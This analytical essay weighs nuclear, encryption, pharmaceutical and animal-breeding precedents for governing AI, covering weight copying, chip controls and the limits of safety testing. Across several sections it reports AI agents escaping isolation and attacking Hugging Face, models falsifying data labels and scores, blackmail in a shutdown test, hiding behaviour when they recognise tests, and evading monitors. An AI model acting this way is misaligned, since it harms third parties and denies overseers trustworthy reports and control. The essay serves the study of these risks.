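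Agency is only partly a design choice. OpenAI chose to build persistent agents, run them with fewer safeguards and isolate them from one another, but the agents found a way around the isolation. The company believes the habit of communicating spread from other training that allowed agents to cooperate, which would make it an unintended result of a training choice. Safeguards that reduce compromises a hundredfold may also not be enough. If one unprotected run in 20 compromised something, one protected run in 2,000 would too, or about five in every 10,000, and OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents.

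Product law is therefore a sensible way to assign responsibility for AI agents, but safety tests designed for tools are likely to miss some of what agents do. A test of a tool checks whether it works and whether people can misuse it. AISI now recommends that evaluators also assume a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and limit in advance what it could do if it tried.

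## Cheap copying and the limits of precedents from physical goods

OpenAI could launch tens of thousands of agents in its July tests because it didn't have to train a new model for each one. Training a model is expensive, but the result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Making another bomb, aircraft or batch of chemicals takes materials or parts that somebody can count, guard or refuse to sell. Many of the rules that people want to borrow for AI depend on that need for physical materials or parts.

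### A second bomb, a second airliner and a second copy

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights on 25,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. These numbers are invented, but they show the proportions. The training run costs:

25,000 × 90 × 24 × $3 = $162 million

If each weight takes two bytes, the finished file is two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can send it anywhere in about four and a half hours.

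Running the copy costs at least $1,800 a day, because a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold only a twenty-fifth of the model, so each running copy needs at least 25 chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) likewise estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. At 25 chips per copy, the 25,000 chips that trained the model could run 1,000 copies of it at once.

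| | What one more requires | What someone who has all the information still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium | The material, and the plants that make it |
| Airliner | Engines and a vast number of other parts | A factory and its suppliers |
| AI model | A few hours of copying | About 25 chips to run it |

Information was a small part of the cost of the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than 80 per cent went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapons. Soviet spies had stolen the plutonium bomb's design by 1945, but the Soviet Union took until 1949 to find enough uranium, make plutonium and test a copy. But someone who steals a model's weights avoids the whole $162 million cost.

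### Controls on scarce matter

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors check that a country's stocks match its records. Stealing plutonium leaves the stock short, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing any of the developer's files, so the developer may never notice.

Chemical controls also work by limiting quantity. In 2006 the United States limited each customer to 9 grams a month of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people were turning into methamphetamine. Domestic methamphetamine production fell for a few years, though Mexican producers using other ingredients took over much of the market. Limiting quantity would not achieve even this partial success with files, because a customer who gets one copy can make a million more.

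Aircraft need spare parts for as long as they fly. After Iran's 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying parts for the F-14 fighters it had sold the country. Iran kept some flying by smuggling in parts and taking others from grounded aircraft, but the usable fleet shrank. An AI model's weights don't wear out, so a developer can't later disable a copy by refusing to service it.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

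The closest precedent for controlling a file is American policy on encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with four technologies, including encryption, which it treats as the cautionary tale.

In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared that the method would spread abroad. According to Vermeer, the agency first tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research. In 1979 it began talking to universities instead, and they agreed to let it review some research, within limits.

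That agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. The government still classed strong encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s companies could generally export only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

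The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strongly encrypting email, in 1991. It soon appeared on computers abroad, and customs investigators spent three years investigating whether he had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules didn't cover books, so anyone could legally send the code overseas in print. Volunteers there later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

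In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to build the control into hardware with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part that gave police access. Hardly anyone wanted the chip anyway, since they could use PGP, which didn't give anyone else a key.

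The courts also made the controls harder to defend. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk containing the same code. He sued and lost in the first court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, also sued, and in 1999 a three-judge appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence for his source code violated freedom of speech. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

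Businesses had already pushed policy in the same direction. A 1996 National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. That year President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in January 2000 his administration let companies export consumer encryption products of any strength after a review.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, although motivated users, probably the ones the NSA worried about most, could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The harm to security lasted much longer, because programmers had built the weak export keys into common standards. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted these keys, which let attackers force a supposedly secure connection to use a key they could break.

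### Which causes of failure AI shares

The most basic cause, that nobody can recall a published file, also applies to AI. Foreign suppliers are a problem again too, because an American ban on publishing weights would not bind DeepSeek, just as American rules did not stop European companies from selling encryption. AI companies also have the same commercial reasons to resist controls that software companies had in the 1990s.

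But the encryption controls came after the important ideas were public. Anyone who understood the mathematics could write a new program, whereas nobody can work out a model's weights from a paper describing it. A developer can keep weights secret until it publishes them or someone steals them. The history of PGP is therefore little evidence against protecting unreleased weights.

Encryption also ran on any home computer, and most of its uses were defensive, so restricting it left ordinary people less safe. AI is more mixed. The constitutional argument may also be weaker for AI, because programmers can read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. No American appeals court appears to have decided whether the argument applies to model weights.

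The United States came close to testing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights, except those already public. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Chips as a physical point of control

The Clipper chip failed partly because customers could encrypt messages without it. Training a leading AI model, however, requires a very large number of advanced chips, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this again gives governments something physical to control. Tim Hwang made a similar argument in 2018, but Sastry and colleagues' version became the standard one. Large data centres are hard to hide, owners can stop others from using their chips, and regulators can measure how much computing power someone has. There are also very few suppliers.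 Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan made most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depended on machines sold only by the Dutch company ASML. By comparison, each item on the main international control list for nuclear equipment had at least six manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues compare making chips and training a model with mining and enriching uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes strategies that other writers have built on the same idea, such as "Chips for Peace", in which countries would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that didn't take part.

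Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel between chips and uranium is weaker than it first looks. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they would nuclear material. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and can be reused to train another model. The most serious difference is that published weights let people skip training, the stage that needs the most chips, whereas someone with a published bomb design still needs fissile material. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains a model, but they do much less to limit who runs one after its weights are released.

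Better training methods also weaken chip controls each year, so the controls are better for delaying a capability than for preventing it. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2026, two points below GPT-5's score from less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took about an eleventh as much computing power to train as GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

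American policy has also moved back and forth. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest. The same day, prosecutors announced they had broken up a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of H200s and similar chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding H200 licences case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, while keeping tighter limits on Nvidia's newer chips. Uranium controls would be much less effective if the main supplier kept changing its rules about who could buy.

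### How quickly capability spreads

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. But at the recent pace of about 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the lag depends partly on how it is measured.

Estimates for hacking are similar. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

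AISI calls the network results weaker evidence because they come from only a few simulations. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate, from October, of a six to seven month cyber lag for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's own figures were more favorable, with GLM-5.3 ahead of two leading American models on one test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

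A developer can also copy some of a model's ability without getting its weights. In distillation, the developer sends another model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers did this with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Their small model answered simple requests similarly to the OpenAI model, but a later study from Berkeley found that such imitations copied the original's style better than its knowledge.

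In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models gained. Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this gap.

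### Copying harm and copying fixes

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and keep a private copy indefinitely. A mistaken release is therefore worse than a mistaken delay, which the developer can end at any time. Z.ai seems to have accepted part of this argument, since it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, but that gave everyone else little time to prepare.

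Cheap copying also helps defenders, because a software fix can be copied to every user, while a physical defect in an aircraft model has to be repaired on each plane. In February 2026 a Claude model found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox 150 later fixed 271 flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

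Open weights can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

The critic has a point, because a fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Mozilla can shorten that gap by sending updates sooner, but a hospital with old equipment may have no update to install.

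Who gets access first therefore matters a lot. Mozilla used Mythos Preview while Anthropic was restricting it to a few organisations, so it could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. If open models stay four to seven months behind, other defenders have about that long to do the same. Early access helps defenders most when the defence is a file, such as a software fix. If a model helped someone design a dangerous virus, the design would spread just as easily, but people would still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

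## Opaque trained systems compared with machines, drugs and bred animals

A developer can copy a model a million times without knowing how it works, because training selects weights that score well and nobody specifies the mechanism. Claude models, for example, use a small set of internal patterns for multi-step reasoning. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), these patterns emerged during training, and the company didn't design or program them.

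This condition, called opacity, means that people can observe what the system does but can't derive it from an understanding of its parts. Opacity weakens some precedents because each older technology had its own method for checking safety, and some of those methods require knowledge that AI developers don't have.

### A wing, a drug and a fox

In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 airliner until one broke. Regulators required the wing to hold 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and it broke at 1.45 times. Engineers used the measurements to correct their calculations and added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement. They could learn so much from one broken wing because they had a design and a theory of how each part carries its load. The test checked the theory, which also covered loads nobody had tried.

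Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. In a Danish trial published in 1970, 84 women who were already taking lithium for bipolar disorder or recurrent depression either stayed on it or unknowingly switched to a placebo. Over five months, 21 of the 39 on the placebo relapsed, and none of the 45 on lithium did. The results of such trials apply to future patients because every pill contains the same substance and those patients resemble the ones in the trial. Trials miss rare harms, so doctors also monitor later patients.

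Breeders rely on selection and long observation. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Only foxes that were friendly towards a human experimenter could breed. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* puts these at about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females in each generation. Several generations later, the foxes sought out people instead of fearing them. *Human Social Evolution* lists other changes that came with tameness although nobody had selected for them, including floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and a less seasonal breeding cycle.

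The experiment is weaker evidence about domestication than people often suppose. Farmers had already bred the foxes' ancestors in captivity for about 50 years, so some of the changes may have begun before Belyaev. The cause of the changes is also disputed, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers a rival explanation. But breeders don't need to settle this to manage their animals. They can watch each generation, which usually differs only a little from its parents, and stop breeding from animals that turn out badly.

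Training an AI model is more like breeding than like designing a wing, because developers select for what they can score and may get other traits as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a possible example in the model the company released that September. During training, Astra got better at controlling its written reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem. OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't directly rewarded this and was still investigating the cause. Developers have to test for a side effect like this one, whereas anyone could see the floppy ears on Belyaev's foxes. Developers may also release a new model to millions of people at once, while the foxes stayed on a farm.

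### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Someone who can't check a design can still count failures. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So the upper bound is about:

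p = 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, as long as n is above 30. In the lithium trial, none of the 45 patients relapsed over five months, so the rule gives an upper bound of about 7 per cent on the relapse rate for that period.

If an AI model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If people then use the model ten million times a day, the tests are consistent with as many as 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

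The true rate could be zero, so the bound is not a forecast. Laplace's rule of succession gives a less pessimistic estimate of 1/3,002, or about 3,300 failures a day. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several risks, each estimated at 3/n, compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. Airbus knew a great deal about its wing before breaking it, so a single test could be enough. AI developers have much less knowledge to add to their test results.

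The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses, that the model stays the same, that failures are independent and that testers notice every failure. All four assumptions are doubtful for AI.

### Different uses, new versions and identical copies

Small differences between a test and real use can greatly change the failure rate. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. OpenAI reports that Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.015 per cent. Without that explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, about 11 times the bound. The bound applies only to the instructions tested, and real users write many other kinds.

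Test results also don't carry over from one version to the next. On the same task, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. The new version was about 200 times better, but a later one could be worse, even after 3,000 clean tests of its predecessor. A drug company that changed its molecule every few months would likewise have to restart its trials each time.

Failures of an AI model are less independent than bad reactions to a drug, because every copy of the model has the same weights. One patient's bad reaction to lithium doesn't cause another's, but an input that makes one copy of a model fail will probably make the others fail too. A model might work well for months and then fail a million times in a day because a harmful instruction had spread online. Similarly, running 100 prompts 30 times each gives far less information than running 3,000 different prompts.

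### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a lithium pill, an AI model can often detect when it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a clean test record is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use, if it misbehaves because it identifies the test scenario as fake.

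In a joint study of September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI measured how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of one training run. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, adds that training meant to make OpenAI's o3 model safer at least doubled its evaluation awareness.

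The rates have since risen further. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6 per cent when Astra reasoned for as long as possible. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. These figures include only written remarks, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

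*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could spot tests when asked, using a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and the real conversations came from public sources that may not represent ordinary use.

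Recognising a test also doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. OpenAI tried to make its tests harder to recognise by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original records, which came from several models. Yet Astra had about half as many serious failures as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model had mentioned a test.

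Volkswagen set a precedent for products that detect tests when it sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Researchers in West Virginia found the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road, which suggests monitoring AI in real use as well as in tests. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software, so investigators could find the instructions responsible and prosecutors could charge the people behind them. A model that learns to behave differently in tests may contain no such instructions.

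### Looking inside the model

Researchers can partly overcome this problem by examining a model's internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool that shows which words a model is internally disposed to use, whether or not it writes them. They matched patterns of activity to words by measuring how small changes in the model's activity affected its later output, averaged over a thousand passages of text.

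Researchers changed these patterns to check that they affect the model's answers. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers eight, and the pattern for "spider" appears while it computes the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered six.

Gurnee and colleagues then used the tool to study evaluation awareness. In their test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, which by the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.7 per cent on the blackmail rate. But in 71 per cent of the runs it said that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model said this in only 3 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in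 13 of 180, or 7 per cent.

This is good evidence that recognising a test can hide bad behaviour, although removing the patterns could have affected the model in other ways. The 180 runs also used only six prompts, so they weren't fully independent. In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't come only from recognising the test.

The patterns the tool finds account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and it works mainly for ideas that the model can express in a single word or word fragment. Gurnee and colleagues call it imperfect and don't claim that all harmful reasoning would show up in it. It can still help developers catch particular problems. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score in a pre-release test, the tool showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false numbers. But nobody can yet calculate from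 a model's weights how it will behave in a new situation, whereas Airbus could calculate the strain on a wing.

Meanwhile, written reasoning has become a less reliable guide. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing Astra to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. But Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, which leaves monitors with only its actions to check. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing models beyond reading what they write.

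Some of this opacity depends on what developers choose to build. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried about looped Transformers, a design technique used in Astra, mainly because other companies might extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. OpenAI was quite confident that Astra's greater control over its reasoning hadn't come from changes in its design. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping written reasoning easy to monitor.

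### The objection that people and firms are opaque too

Hospitals rely on surgeons' training, records of past operations and the threat of losing a licence. Nobody inspects a surgeon's brain, and surgeons themselves couldn't describe most of what happens in it. Regulators also supervise banks without understanding every employee. These comparisons raise the question of why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

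The objection is right that people can trust something they don't understand. But a surgeon's record is useful because the same person will do the next operation, while a new version of an AI model may behave differently from the last. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a fault can appear in every hospital that uses the model on the same day, unlike one surgeon's bad habit. Penalties are a much less certain check on an AI agent than on an employee.

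Records help only if the person being supervised doesn't control them. In the early 1990s Nick Leeson ran both trading and record-keeping in Singapore for Barings, a British bank. He hid his losses until they reached £827 million and the bank collapsed in 1995. A model's written reasoning has a similar weakness, because the model produces it. Logs of the model's actions kept by separate software are better evidence, as long as the model can't alter them.

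An AI model can build a track record much faster than a surgeon can. A popular model could reach ten million uses in a day, and if none failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would drop to 3 in ten million. A developer could therefore release a model to a few users first and expand access as the record grows. This approach is sensible for failures that people notice soon and can fix, but it helps much less with failures that stay hidden for months or are so harmful that even one would be unacceptable.

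## The nuclear comparison, and development by companies instead of states

People who worry about AI failures so harmful that even one would be unacceptable usually compare AI to nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) says this analogy appears to have won out over at least fifty others. Even if AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, it may need different controls, partly because private companies are developing it, whereas a government built the bomb.

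### Hatz's review of 43 works

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, surveyed the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, then followed up the references. She excluded works limited to proposals for extending existing law to particular uses, such as AI weapons, which left 43.

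The 43 works cover four topics: how scientists and governments handled the bomb in its first years, strategy between rival powers, international agencies and treaties, and safety rules within a single country. The works on safety rules are the newest, and they draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations.

Writers in all four groups concede large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is software, which inspectors can't weigh, and it is changing unusually fast. Private companies lead its development. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bomb's effects were clear after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that even without a close likeness, people can use the analogy to describe rivalry between states, warn about policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily.

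She is mostly right about vocabulary. One team she cites combined the "security dilemma" of nuclear rivals with economists' models of patent races. They found that investing in safety can increase total risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. That result depends on the model's assumptions, not on whether AI resembles a bomb. But the students in Gilovich's study changed their recommendations because of irrelevant reminders of past wars, and a word like "deterrence" could affect officials in the same way.

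Warnings drawn from history need a closer likeness between the past case and AI than Hatz allows. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He argues that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. This warning is good only if secrets leak from AI companies about as easily as they leaked from Los Alamos. Likewise, someone who says that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI has to know which feature made the policy succeed and show that AI lacks that feature, which takes the same causal knowledge as recommending the policy.

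The nuclear comparison requires the least similarity between nuclear technology and AI when it is used to make proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s, serious people proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so nobody can call a similar plan for AI unthinkable. But the American version, the Baruch Plan, failed, so the precedent is no evidence that governments would agree to such a plan.

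### Four policies from one history

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Both comparisons invoke the project's urgent national effort to beat a rival but omit its secrecy. Germany didn't know how hard the United States was working on a bomb, whereas American officials who announce an AI race give China a reason to speed up.

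Sam Altman prefers the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for governing AI. In 2023 he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Their proposal included inspections but no equivalent of the line between civilian and military use that nuclear inspectors rely on. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero point out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so an inspector who finds a country making either has reason for suspicion. AI has no such line, since the same model can write a hospital's software and the code to attack it. But Klyman and Piliero overstate how sharp the nuclear line is. France has separated plutonium to make reactor fuel, and India made its 1974 test device with plutonium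 from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, which gave both a reason not to attack. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea to AI. Under their "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", as Hatz describes it, rival powers hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each expects the other to sabotage its data centres if it tries. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance how each side would escalate.

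The proposal relies on mutual vulnerability, as nuclear deterrence does, but lacks an unmistakable trigger. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, while a training run looks much like other work in a data centre. Sabotage deters only if the rival notices the project, decides it is dangerous enough to attack, and then succeeds. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is a closer precedent. Some historians think that attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to seek a bomb in secret.

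People also use the history of nuclear power, as opposed to nuclear weapons, to warn about public fear of AI. *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that public backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed the nuclear industry, and that one large AI disaster could do the same to AI. This account leaves out the economics of reactors. American orders for new reactors peaked in the early 1970s and had almost stopped by 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. CNAS concludes that policymakers should prevent a disaster, but people who think fear was the whole problem could use the same history to argue for weaker rules. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects to weaker rules for nuclear power itself, where governments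 want to loosen safety requirements so that reactors can supply AI data centres.

Nuclear history can even support letting a rival catch up. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby notes that atomic bombs have been used in war only while the United States was the one country that had them. He suggests that a somewhat stronger China might be stabilising, though a single war is weak evidence for this.

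### Gibbons on launch authority and custody

Gibbons accepts one part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and she thinks decisions about AI models need limits too.

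The analogy fails, she argues, because a president faces checks that a chief executive doesn't. Voters elect the president, Congress can impeach, the cabinet can declare the president unfit, and officers can refuse an illegal order. AI executives answer to investors. Her point about voters is convincing, but some of the other checks would be too slow to stop a nuclear launch that takes minutes. An AI release is easier to check because a board or regulator could spend weeks reviewing the model beforehand.

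Gibbons's next objection concerns custody. American nuclear doctrine requires "surety", meaning that weapons must be kept safe, secure and under control so that nobody can steal one or set it off by accident. But AI companies make money by spreading their product widely. She cites the Hugging Face attack as her example of failed custody and recommends stricter test environments, delays in releasing more capable models, and strict limits on AI improving itself.

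She says that the agents came to believe they had to leave the test environment to succeed. But METR found that they could already have passed without attacking Hugging Face. That makes the failure harder to prevent, because giving agents only solvable tasks wouldn't remove the motive. Her argument also doesn't separate guarding a model's weights from controlling who uses the model. A company can guard the weights as closely as a weapon while selling access to millions of people, and cut off customers who misuse it. Surety is a sensible standard for the weights but can't be applied to a product that anyone may use.

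### Gibbons on the Manhattan Project

Gibbons begins her criticism of the Manhattan Project framing with Albert Einstein. In a 1939 letter written by the physicist Leo Szilard, Einstein told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and hinted that Germany could be building them. He later called signing it his biggest regret.

The Manhattan Project's later history is a better warning than Einstein's regret. By late 1944 Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of that finding. By then the project had its own momentum, and officials had another use for the bomb, against Japan. A government that starts an AI race because of China should therefore decide beforehand what evidence about China would make it slow down. This doesn't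 show that Einstein was wrong to sign the letter, since German scientists had discovered fission only months earlier and nobody in America could rule out a German bomb.

### The *Foreign Affairs* essay

The other main critique of September 2026 is an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, an American journal of international relations. Minval Politika carries it in Russian as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, and Digi24 summarises it in Romanian in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. The essay's main criticism is that people get the nuclear history itself wrong, whereas Gibbons objects to how they apply it to AI.

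In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, and admirers credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the atomic energy agency's inspectors. The essay gives other reasons for many of the countries that stopped:

- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, which included offers of protection and threats to withdraw it.
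- Israel bombed facilities in Iraq and Syria, and Libya gave in to American and British pressure.
- Sweden and Switzerland found the weapons too expensive.
- Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies.
- South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid was ending.

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to get nuclear weapons and did. China and France, which already had them, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

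The essay also attributes the 81 years without nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

This is a good correction, but the treaty also helped governments apply pressure. A government has to know about a secret weapons programme before it can threaten a country over it. In 1992 the agency's inspectors took samples in North Korea which showed that the country's account of its plutonium was false. The inspectors couldn't stop the programme, but they gave other governments evidence to act on. An AI agency could do the same, though it would probably achieve little without American and Chinese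 support.

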